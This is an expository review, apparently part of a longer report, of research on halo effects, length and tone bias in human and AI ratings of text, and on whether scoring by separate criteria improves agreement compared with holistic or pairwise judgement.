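Most students denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version reported the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Telling raters to judge each criterion separately may therefore achieve little, because people can't correct for an influence they don't notice. However, the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, and raters might resist a halo effect better when judging whether a statement is true.

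### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

For AI outputs, the ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset look at first like a strong halo. Wang and colleagues report how closely the scores for four narrower criteria followed the score for helpfulness, both in this dataset and in its predecessor, HelpSteer:

| Criterion | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
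|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores share 89% of their variation (the square of their correlation), so the second score adds little to the first.

Much of this overlap comes from the definitions. The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count completeness as part of correctness, so an answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for loses points on both. The two scores can still differ. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. One response is "No" and the other says the same thing in a full sentence. Both get 4 out of 4 for correctness, but the full sentence gets only 3 for helpfulness.

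Wang and colleagues think correctness became more important because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, which left factual errors as the main difference between good and bad ones. The number of raters may also have contributed, since HelpSteer had one rater per answer and HelpSteer2 had at least three. Averaging several ratings reduces the random error that weakens correlations.

The low figures for complexity and verbosity don't show that raters resisted the halo effect either. These scales run from simple to complex and from short to long, and neither end is better, so a good overall impression wouldn't clearly push the score up or down.

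### Mismatched answers and confident errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested the question by experiment. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors:

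- Is the text harmful or offensive?
- Does it contain mistakes in grammar or spelling?
- Does it go beyond what a chatbot should do, for example by offering to make a phone call?
- Does it repeat itself?
- Does it refuse a reasonable request?
- Does it ignore instructions on format or length?
- Does it go off topic?
- Is it factually incorrect?
- Does it misrepresent information from the request?
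- Does it contradict itself?

The researchers then used Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. It gives each error a weight, the number of points the error takes off the overall score, and sets the weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations had much smaller ones. The other four errors were also the rarest, so people may still mind them.

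The small weight for factual errors could mean that people care little about facts when they give an overall score, or that they don't notice the errors. The second group of raters could also have missed many factual errors, which would make the regression underestimate how much such errors matter.

The evidence for a halo effect comes from an attention check. In some pairs, one of the two texts was the same model's answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but it is no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. Under the instructions, correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Raters nevertheless marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, though not more repetition, refusals or formatting errors.

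Hosking and colleagues created the mismatch between prompts and answers themselves, so a real connection between relevance and truth can't explain this result. They suspect that raters form a first impression and then expect a bad answer to contain errors. Some raters may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong as an answer to this prompt", despite the instructions.

A second experiment tested the effect of style. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked errors in the resulting texts, and the researchers checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of texts with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

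| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers counted the most factual errors of the first three kinds in cautious texts and the fewest in authoritative texts. The researchers found the opposite order. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 texts at most, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for chance to explain.

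Raters also overlooked repetition, which they could see on the page. In authoritative texts, the crowd workers marked repetition in 1.2% and the researchers in 10.5%, compared with 3.2% and 5.1% when the model had no special instruction. The result for facts might show only the weak form of the halo, in which raters use tone in place of knowledge they lack, because facts are hard to check. The result for repetition suggests that the strong form occurs too, although it rests on only a handful of repetitive texts.

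People also gave assertive texts higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

The models in these experiments date from 2023, but similar effects have appeared since. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined human ratings of eight systems on a benchmark of emotional writing. The systems' ranking by number of emojis used nearly matched their ranking by rating (a correlation of 0.90), and each extra emoji was associated with a rating about 0.16 points higher. This is only a correlation, though, and emojis can be a legitimate way to express emotion.

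Tone can also influence language models that rate outputs in place of people. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate answer sound more confident shifted the verdicts by at most 2 percentage points with one prompting method, but by 8 to 14 points with another.

### Asking about accuracy alone

If length or tone influences raters' overall verdicts, a separate question about accuracy might lead them to disregard it. Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* with 40 general questions. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each question, varying in length, factual errors and language errors, and edited the answers where necessary. Crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and GPT-4 itself compared the answers in pairs. The judges first chose the better answer overall, then in a second round chose the better one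 separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language.

The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The ratings of two answers, R_A and R_B, predict the score of A against B, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

One comparison shows whether length affects accuracy ratings. Take a fully correct answer of about 50 words and an answer of about 100 words with roughly three minor factual errors. The correct answer should win easily on accuracy. Its ratings imply these expected scores:

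| Judges | Overall verdict | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 41% | 40% |
| Experts | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

The separate question made a large difference for GPT-4 and practically none for people. Crowd workers still rated the longer, partly false answer higher on accuracy. They may not have checked the facts at all, but raters who guessed would have picked the correct answer half the time, so length probably influenced their accuracy ratings too. The expert figures are less certain because the experts judged only a sample of 200 pairs in the first round.

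The comparison between people and GPT-4 isn't entirely fair, because people answered all three questions on one page, while GPT-4 received each question in a separate request. When Wu and Aji put all three questions to GPT-4 in a single request, the correct answer's expected score on accuracy was 63%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking about accuracy at all, and the rest from asking about it in a separate request.

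### The size of the effect

Halo effects can be present but too small to matter much. In *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025), 315 trainee English teachers from Germany and Switzerland made 6,300 judgments of student essays, both overall and by criterion. An essay's language and content influenced ratings of its other qualities, but these effects were much smaller than the teachers' accuracy, which was medium to strong for both kinds of rating. Teachers who spent more time and switched between essays more often were more accurate, while those with more experience of assessing texts tended to be less accurate.

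This result is more encouraging than the one for crowd workers and factual errors. One likely reason is that teachers can find most of what they need in the essay itself, while a rater checking facts has to look elsewhere. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment agreed least about factual errors (0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). Only their ratings of factual errors changed when the answer was irrelevant.

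### Remedies and their costs

Raters can judge one criterion per pass, for example by scoring all the answers for accuracy before scoring any for clarity. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive language models that scored Brazilian essays on five criteria. Sending a separate request for each criterion cut the median measure of halo from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six models.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), less halo didn't mean a closer match with human ratings. Three language models judged texts and dialogues from seven collections, either one criterion at a time or with all the criteria in view. They matched the human labels slightly more often when they saw all the criteria, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, but there was no clear difference once one collection of learner essays was excluded. The human labels may themselves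 contain a halo, though, in which case avoiding it wouldn't improve a model's match with them.

Scoring five criteria separately takes an automated rater five times as many requests, although Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises far less than fivefold. For human raters, the extra work is mostly rereading, and on later passes they may still remember what they thought of an answer.

Giving each criterion to different people, which Coyne recommends for other reasons, also keeps any one person's private impression from affecting more than one rating. Hosking and colleagues partly tested this by having the people who looked for errors give overall scores too. In almost every case, the errors they reported correlated more strongly with their own overall scores than with those from a separate group. The researchers attribute this to people weighing errors more heavily after looking for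 them. The same pattern would appear if people's overall impressions influenced which errors they reported. Using different people reduces both effects.

But assigning a different rater to each criterion doesn't remove an influence that affects every rater. A person hired only to check facts still sees an answer's confident tone. In the calculation above, tone raised the ratings for accuracy and clarity no matter who gave them, so the correlation would remain 0.5 with two different raters. Using separate raters also requires as many people per answer as there are criteria.

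Yes-or-no questions don't remove the halo effect by themselves, since the crowd workers who marked factual errors in mismatched answers were already answering yes or no. Questions that raters can settle by looking at the text, such as whether the answer refuses the request, seem to help. Narrow questions take time to write and answer. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of texts for errors and £0.30 to give a pair overall scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, warns that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another. Five criteria form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

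The most direct remedy is to hide the feature that causes the halo. The silent interviews in Nisbett and Wilson's study did this, and the difference in ratings of the lecturer's appearance practically disappeared. With AI outputs, it is easy to hide the source of a text. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a human or an AI as the source biased people's judgments of whether a comment was logical but hardly changed their confidence in those judgments. Automated raters can be swayed too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a sentence saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed a business model shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points.

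Removing a name or a label takes almost no effort, but tone and length are harder to hide because they are part of the text. Someone would have to rewrite every answer in the same neutral style, without adding or correcting errors, before the fact-checker saw it. Another rater would still need the original to judge its tone.

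## Agreement between raters: split and overall scores in science, work and school

Two raters who score each criterion separately might agree more than two who each give a single overall score, even if neither rater keeps the criteria fully distinct. Researchers have tested this on conference talks, jobs and schoolwork. Splitting the scores raised agreement in most of these studies, but part of the increase comes from arithmetic rather than better judgment.

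### Conference talks and posters

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, once refused to have its reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion because nobody had compared that method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Some participants gave each talk at a scientific convention one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria.

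Raters who used the criteria agreed more in four of the six sessions. Three of those differences were statistically significant, as was the difference across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, on posters, criterion ratings again produced higher agreement, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Splitting may have helped less with posters than with talks because people can look at a poster for as long as they like, whereas they hear a talk only once, at the speaker's pace. If so, splitting might also help less with grant proposals, which reviewers can reread. Alternatively, there may have been too few poster ratings to detect a difference.

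Arkes and colleagues also found that criterion ratings varied less than overall ratings in 35 of 43 sessions. That is far too consistent to be chance, but it may be weak evidence of how well people judged, because the average of five ratings usually varies less than a single rating.

### How averaging raises agreement

When a rater scores five criteria, averaging the scores cancels out some of their random error. Raters can therefore agree more on the average than on a single overall score, even if none of the five criteria was easier to judge than overall quality.

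Suppose all five criteria reflect the same underlying quality, which varies between talks with a variance of 1. Each rating also contains random error with a variance of 1. If two raters each give one rating per talk, their ratings correlate at

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

If each rater averages five ratings with unrelated errors, the error variance falls to 0.2, and the raters' averages correlate at

1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83

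The halo effect reduces this gain. If half the error variance comes from a rater's general impression of the talk, it pushes all five ratings the same way and doesn't cancel. Averaging then reduces only the other half, from 0.5 to 0.1, and the correlation is

1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.63

If all the error comes from the general impression, the correlation stays at 0.50, and the four extra ratings add nothing.

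Higher agreement that comes from averaging criterion ratings is still useful because the final score contains less random error. Averaging several people's overall ratings has the same effect. A company could therefore use criterion ratings as a cheap substitute for hiring more raters, but the higher agreement wouldn't be evidence that single criteria are easier to judge.

Researchers can check in two ways whether splitting does more than this. They can measure agreement on each criterion separately, before any averaging. They can also have people rate the parts and then give their own overall verdict, which should improve if thinking about the parts improves judgment.

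### Rating a job task by task

Cornelius and Lyness tried the second approach in 1980 with 115 workers, who rated their own jobs on 13 scales and did so again three to eight weeks later. Some methods had them rate the job as a whole, and others had them start with its separate tasks. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, an investment firm's summary of the experiment, gives the correlation between the first and second ratings for each method:

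| Method | What the workers rated | Correlation between occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | The whole job on 13 scales | .80 |
| Split, combined by a formula | Each task on 13 scales | .82 |
| Split, then overall | Each task on 13 scales, then the whole job on the same scales | .60 |

Workers agreed with one another most when a formula combined their task ratings. Plain overall ratings were just as stable over time and matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts just as well. Rating the tasks first and then the whole job gave the worst results on all three measures.

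Both split methods began with the same task ratings and differed only in whether a formula or the raters combined them. People who rated the tasks first gave worse overall ratings than people who skipped that step, so the higher agreement probably came from the formula and not because rating the tasks helped people think about their jobs.

This counts against the idea, which follows from cognitive load theory, that raters should score each criterion before giving an overall verdict. However, the workers may have been tired. In a job with 20 tasks, they would have given 260 ratings before reaching the first overall question. Rating four or five criteria per item would be much less work. The workers also split their jobs into tasks and rated each task on all 13 scales, which is closer to judging a text claim by claim than one criterion at a time.

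Later research on jobs is mixed. *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* cites a second study, Lyness and Cornelius (1982), alongside the first as evidence that overall ratings aren't necessarily more demanding and that the answer depends on the measure. But Butler and Harvey (1988) compared untrained undergraduates, graduate students with training, and professional job analysts, and found that none of them could make accurate and reliable overall judgments. They attributed this to raters having too much information to combine.

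The experiment with the eight-digit number only partly supports Butler and Harvey, because agreement on the overall items was lower only when students had to remember the number.

Splitting can also improve ratings without making them good. *Call Me Old Fashioned* (2001), a thesis on job analysis, found that split ratings came closer than overall ratings to an outside analysis of the same work, but it concluded that agreement was inadequate for every type of rater and every questionnaire.

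Overall ratings are much cheaper than detailed ones, but according to Morgeson and colleagues, the case for them assumes that they provide the same information. Gibson, Harvey and Harris (2007), in *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity*, tested that assumption on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which uses a single question for each of 42 general work activities. They compared its ratings with those from a questionnaire that asks about several narrower activities and combines the answers statistically. The two sets of ratings matched poorly, and agreement between raters was low. The poor match shows that the two questionnaires aren't interchangeable, but it can't show which one is wrong, and they may differ in more than how finely they split the work.

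### School grades

Swedish schools and universities select students by their grades, so disagreement between teachers can cost a student a place. For Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, 24 teachers graded the same student work after the researchers had randomly assigned them to an analytic or a holistic method. These were the results:

| Measure | Analytic grading | Holistic grading |
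|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the grade | 66% | 46% |
| Cohen's kappa | .60 | .41 |
| Rank correlation | .97 | .94 |

Chance does not explain most of the 20-point gap in agreement. Based on the kappas, teachers would have agreed by chance about 15% of the time with analytic grading and 8% with holistic grading.

The rank correlations, which measure whether teachers put the work in the same order regardless of the grades they gave, were almost perfect with both methods. Teachers who graded holistically already agreed on which work was better, but disagreed on where one grade ended and the next began. The analytic method seems to have brought those boundaries closer together. Raters who only choose the better of two texts don't need such boundaries, so they might gain much less from splitting.

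Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic*, repeated the comparison with 74 teachers, some grading English as a foreign language and others mathematics. Analytic grading produced higher agreement in both subjects, but the effect was larger in English and statistically significant only there. Mathematics teachers may already agree on what counts as a correct solution, which would leave less for splitting to improve. The sample is also small, averaging 18 or 19 teachers for each combination of subject and method.

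The teachers also had to justify their grades. Holistic graders referred to the grading criteria more often, while analytic graders were much more likely to mention grade levels without saying which criteria the work had met. A teacher who has already graded the parts can explain the final grade by saying that most of them earned a B. That may be a sensible summary, or she may have averaged the partial grades without thinking about the work as a whole. Either way, analytic grading made the grades more consistent but the reasons less informative. The smaller study had found no major difference in how teachers justified their grades, so analytic grading may not always make the reasons less informative.

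Studies of grading also use "analytic" for more than one kind of splitting. Before giving a final grade, a teacher can grade separate qualities of an essay or separate pieces of work from the same student. Higher agreement from grading separate pieces of work wouldn't show that single criteria are easier to judge.

*Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026) found no advantage for splitting in the grading of undergraduate essays. Two assessors scored each essay using either a holistic grading guide (212 essays) or an analytic one (62 essays), and every assessor gave both a holistic and an analytic score. The two scores didn't differ significantly, regardless of the guide used or the assessor's experience. Experienced assessors, however, came closer to the essay's final grade.

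Agreement between split and overall scores is weaker evidence against splitting when the same assessor gives both, because the assessor can make them match, either on purpose or because one general impression influences both. Singer and LeMahieu (2011) studied this problem in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*. Randomly assigning each assessor to one method, as in the Swedish experiments, avoids it.

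Similar average scores also don't guarantee similar agreement. If two assessors give an essay 60 and 70 by one method and 65 and 65 by the other, the average is the same, but the assessors agree only when using the second. The finding about experience may also be flawed, because if universities give experienced assessors more say in the final grade, their scores will be closer to it even if they judge no better than others.

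### Agreement on single criteria

Comparing final scores can't show whether raters agree on the separate criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures, though their main question was whether language models could replace human graders. They used 631 answers by German students to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five trained people had rated each answer on a list of criteria, most of them yes-or-no questions.

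The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa. These are the figures for the four economics tasks, in which students discussed nudging people to save energy, pilots' pay, a startup's location and a municipal wind park:

| Criterion | Nudging | Pilots' pay | Startup | Wind park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a serious attempt? | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
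| Does it refer to the problem? | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Does it reach a clear conclusion? | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Is the economic argument coherent? | 0.17 | not rated | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Does it mention specific arguments? | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| How coherent is it, from 0 to 3? | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| How many arguments does it make, up to four? | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
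| Average score | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Raters can disagree even on a narrow question. In the nudging task, they agreed hardly more than chance would predict on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, though this seems easy to judge by reading the answer. Baumartz and colleagues trace the problem mainly to one rater, who seems to have understood "conclusion" differently.

Like kappa, alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers get the same rating. When raters judged whether answers in the pilots' pay task were serious attempts, they all agreed on 93% of the answers, but alpha was only 0.15.

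In the medical tasks, 32 of 72 alphas, including those for the average scores, reached a level that the researchers consider at least tentatively acceptable. In economics, only 5 of 31 did. Most of the medical questions asked whether an answer mentioned a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment. In the task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, alpha was above 0.9 for two of the treatment questions but only 0.08 for another. The two fields also had different raters, doctoral students for medicine and student assistants for economics, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

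In all four economics tasks, agreement on the average score was at least as high as on any criterion that went into it. ("Serious attempt" was a filter and didn't count toward the average.) Baumartz and colleagues calculated this score from the criterion ratings, and averaging alone would make it more consistent than most of its parts. They take the result to mean that raters agree more on a holistic assessment than on its parts, but testing that would require asking raters for an overall judgment, which they didn't do.

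### What the task and the raters' experience explain

Splitting should raise agreement most when raters agree on each quality but disagree about how much each one counts, because a formula then combines everyone's ratings using the same weights.

If mathematics teachers already agree on the overall grade, splitting it into criteria can't reduce disagreement much. Splitting also helps less when a criterion is almost as vague as the overall question, because raters can disagree about both for the same reasons. For example, "How coherent is the argument?" leaves much more room for interpretation than "Does the answer mention antibiotics?"

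The effect of experience is less clear, partly because researchers define it differently. Cornelius and Lyness found that time in a job made no difference to how well workers rated it, but more educated workers did better. Chamberlain and colleagues studied experience of assessing, which is closer to the skill a rater needs, since years of working as a bank teller don't necessarily teach someone to rate that job.

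*Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a study by Barkaoui in which novice and experienced raters differed less in severity when they used analytic scales than when they used holistic ones. Splitting may therefore help most when novices and experts rate the same material. With a holistic scale, experts can apply standards they have learned over years, while novices have to make up their own. Separate criteria make some of the experts' standards explicit.

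That fits the expertise reversal effect, but not Butler and Harvey's finding that even professional analysts gave unreliable overall ratings. The two results could both hold if experience only helps when it has taught people how to combine the information they have. An assessor may have graded hundreds of essays for the same course, while an analyst may rate jobs that have little in common.

### Ten colleges or sixty

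The number of items people rate can matter, as well as the number of criteria. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), participants evaluated colleges in two experiments and job applicants in a third. They gave an overall rating based on all the information, and rated each characteristic independently. The researchers added up the separate ratings in two ways, with equal weights and with weights based on how important each participant considered each characteristic.

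In the experiments on colleges, the combined ratings followed the four characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, but the method of analysis favored this result. The researchers used linear regression, which predicts each rating from a weighted sum of the characteristics. The combined ratings were themselves sums, so they were likely to fit. An overall rating can depend on combinations of characteristics, as when someone values a college's low fees only if the teaching is good. In a regression on the separate characteristics, that preference would look like inconsistency.

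Participants also chose between two colleges at a time, which is a fairer test. The ranking from their separate ratings matched these choices better than the ranking from their overall ratings. In the second experiment, this advantage appeared with 10 colleges but not with 60.

Rating 60 colleges on four characteristics takes 240 ratings, compared with 60 for overall scores, so participants may have become tired or careless. If they were tired, shorter sessions would restore the advantage of splitting. Alternatively, they may have got better at overall ratings with practice, as they settled on what mattered to them, in which case splitting would help mainly at the start of a long project.

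### Why people still prefer overall ratings

In all three experiments, participants preferred to give overall ratings, even though the combined ratings did better on the researchers' measures. Arkes and colleagues tested an explanation they call "gamesmanship". An overall rating makes it easier to count things that appeal to the rater but shouldn't matter. For example, a manager who likes an applicant because they support the same football team can give them a higher overall score without having to explain it.

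The experiment with job applicants gives this idea some support. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics, so less relevant information may have had more influence on the overall ratings. But this doesn't show why participants preferred overall ratings. People can give weight to irrelevant information without meaning to, as the students who watched the cold lecturer apparently did. They may also prefer overall ratings because answering one question is less work than answering several. Participants also preferred overall ratings for colleges, where it is less obvious what an illegitimate reason would be.

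A more direct test would be to remove the tempting but irrelevant information from some of the applications. The preference for overall ratings should weaken in those cases if gamesmanship is the reason for it, but stay the same if people mainly want less work.

People can also have a good reason to prefer overall ratings. Strategic Finance's *Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems and Employee Ratings* points out that supervisors who use their own judgment can consider aspects of an employee's work that nobody can measure precisely, but their judgment can also be biased. A fixed list of criteria keeps out both these aspects and the bias. Someone who rates a conference talk on five criteria may have nowhere to record that the speaker presented the same results last year. Her overall rating would reflect this, but might then agree less with the ratings of people who hadn't noticed. A space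 for comments would let her report the problem without changing her scores on unrelated criteria.

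## Scoring by criteria against comparing two whole texts

The participants who evaluated colleges rated them one at a time and also chose between two. Those are different tasks, whether the question is about the whole or about one criterion. Anyone who collects judgments therefore makes two separate choices, which give four ways to ask:

| | Score one text | Compare two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | Which answer is better? |
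| By criterion | How accurate is this answer, from 0 to 4? | Which answer is more accurate? |

All the teachers in the Swedish trials gave grades, while Wu and Aji's judges always compared two answers. Each study used only one of these methods, so both designs can show what splitting judgments into criteria does.

*Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of judging whole texts. Fourteen students judged 183 texts in which Belgian schoolchildren explained to an alien what a school is. Two of the students scored each text against five examples worth 70 to 130 points, and the other twelve chose the better of two texts. Both methods were highly consistent and measured much the same thing, but the scores from the first method bunched in the middle of the scale.

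Many comparisons set a scored rubric against an overall pairwise choice, which changes two things at once. One example would be comparing HelpSteer2's ratings with HelpSteer3-Preference's choices. If the pairwise choices worked better, the reason could be that raters judged the whole answer, that they compared answers instead of scoring them, or both.

### How choices become a scale

Education researchers call the top right-hand cell comparative judgement. It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that people may be more consistent when they compare things than when they judge them singly. Thurstone also worked out how to place items on a scale using only such comparisons, with the help of the normal distribution. In 1952 Bradley and Terry published a version with a simpler curve, the one that reward models use:

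P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the quality values of the two texts. If A has a value of 2.0 and B a value of 0.5, A should win 82% of the time.

In practice the values are unknown, so a computer looks for the ones that best fit the judges' choices. Judges don't have to compare every pair. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will end up above C even if nobody has compared them. A judge's strictness doesn't affect the result, because a judge who thinks half a point less of every text still sees the same difference between A and B.

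### What scale separation reliability measures

Researchers usually report the quality of such a scale as its scale separation reliability. The value for each text is an estimate, and its error shrinks as judges compare the text more often. Scale separation reliability is the share of the variation between the estimates that isn't error. If the estimates have a variance of 4.0 and the average error variance is 0.4, then

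reliability = (4.0 − 0.4) / 4.0 = 0.90

This figure describes a scale that many judges produced together, so it isn't directly comparable with a correlation between two individual markers. Averaging across markers reduces random error, just as averaging across criteria does. If two markers correlate at .50, because their errors vary as much as the essays' quality does, the average marks of two panels of nine such markers will correlate at 1 / (1 + 1/9) = .90. The individual markers are equally good in both cases, so a reliability of .90 for comparisons and a correlation of .50 between two markers don't show that comparing is better.

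Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines. They conclude that scale separation reliability is a reasonable substitute for inter-rater reliability, but that researchers should require at least .8 instead of the usual .7. Researchers usually check inter-rater reliability by dividing the judges into two groups and correlating the scales they produce, which measures only how well the groups agree.

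The reliability figure can also be too high. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, reanalyzed comparisons of 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam taken at about 16. Reliability was .97 when software chose the pairs adaptively, using the results of earlier comparisons, and .72 when it chose them at random. Yet the scores from the random pairs better predicted the students' other English results.

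High reliability takes many comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of .70 requires 10 to 14 comparisons per text, and .90 requires 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two texts, so 12 per text would mean 600 comparisons for 100 texts. Kinnear and colleagues consider 10 per item generally sufficient.

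### The same judges in three cells

*An Exploration of Comparative Judgement for Evaluating Writing Performances* (Sickinger, 2023) covers three of the four cells with the same judges and texts. The 27 judges were Austrian teachers, trainee teachers and other educators, 18 of whom had trained as raters for a national English test. The 300 texts came from that test. Half were short emails about a school project on saving the planet, and half were longer stories about being home alone.

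The judges compared whole scripts, compared them separately on each of four criteria, and scored them from 0 to 7 on the same criteria. The criteria were task achievement (whether the text did what the task asked), coherence and cohesion, grammar, and vocabulary. Three groups of judges used these methods in different orders, at least a week apart. No judge gave a script an overall score.

Judges in both kinds of comparison had nearly identical one-page summaries of the criteria, so any difference between the two should come from asking separate questions, not from telling judges what to look for.

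| | Whole scripts compared | Scripts compared by criterion | Scripts scored by criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, short scripts | .91 | .90 to .92 | .85 to .89 |
| Reliability, long scripts | .91 | .89 to .91 | .81 to .87 |
| Average time, short scripts | 35 seconds per pair | 126 seconds per pair for all four criteria | 283 seconds per script |
| Average time, long scripts | 56 seconds per pair | 160 seconds per pair for all four criteria | 464 seconds per script |
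| Judges who rated the method's ease at 8 or more out of 10 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Splitting the comparison into four criteria made almost no difference to reliability but took about three times as long. Each session included 14 comparisons for every script, so a short script took about 8 minutes of judging time for whole comparisons and 29 minutes for all four criteria. One rater needed less than 5 minutes to score it, but the scoring times are less precise because raters estimated them afterwards, while software timed the comparisons.

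The reliabilities for scoring were calculated for one criterion at a time, with a statistic closely related to the one used for comparisons. When Sickinger analyzed all four criterion scores together, reliability rose to .95 for short scripts and .94 for long ones, above the figure for whole comparisons. Some of that increase comes from combining several ratings. The analysis also treats a rater's four scores as independent evidence, so a halo effect would inflate the reliability.

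Judges also departed from the group's scale less often when they compared texts than when they scored them by criteria. On a common measure of this inconsistency, three of the 27 judges exceeded the usual limit in any comparison session, while 14 did so when scoring at least one criterion. Sickinger warns that the values for comparing and scoring aren't directly comparable. The three who exceeded the limit when comparing were two trainee teachers and a teacher who had never used a formal marking scale. Experienced teachers who knew such a scale but had no rater training were about as consistent as the trained raters, though there were only four such teachers.

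The judges' opinions don't support the premise that single criteria are easier to judge. Comparing by criterion was the least popular method, and most judges preferred scoring, which they already knew. One found it easier to concentrate on a single criterion, but another found it very hard to think about only one. Several complained about repeatedly reading the same scripts, which is the extra load that cognitive load theory would predict.

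### Four criteria, nearly one ranking

The scales built from comparing whole scripts correlated at .85 to .93 with those built from comparing scripts on a single criterion. Grammar had the highest correlation, at .93 for short scripts and .91 for long ones.

Random error limits how high these correlations can be. Two scales with reliabilities of .91 and .90 should correlate at no more than about √(.91 × .90) = .905, even if they measure the same thing. The correlation for grammar in short scripts is slightly above this limit, which can happen when the same judges make similar errors on both scales. The separate question about grammar therefore added almost nothing to the overall ranking. Task achievement in the long scripts added a little more, with a correlation of .85 against a limit of .90.

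This could be a halo effect, or it could be that pupils who know more English tend to have both better grammar and a larger vocabulary.

The results of comparing and scoring on the same criterion correlated less closely, at .78 to .86, so switching from comparing to scoring changed the order of the scripts more than switching from the whole text to grammar did. This was partly because the scores contained more random error.

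### What judges paid attention to

After comparing whole scripts, 26 judges described what they had considered. Of these, 21 mentioned task achievement at least indirectly, 18 mentioned coherence, 16 vocabulary and 13 grammar. Judges tended to list more features after scoring than after comparing, probably because a comparison can end as soon as one difference settles it, while a scorer has to decide which description on the scale fits the text.

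Sickinger then asked eight experienced judges to think aloud while they compared scripts. Six usually read both scripts in turn before deciding, much as they would when scoring. The other two skimmed both scripts for telling phrases and chose as soon as they could. In about 15 minutes, the two skimmers judged 28 and 24 pairs of short scripts, while the others judged 6 to 12 each. The skimmers had been no less consistent than the others in the main study, but two people are too few to show that skimming is safe.

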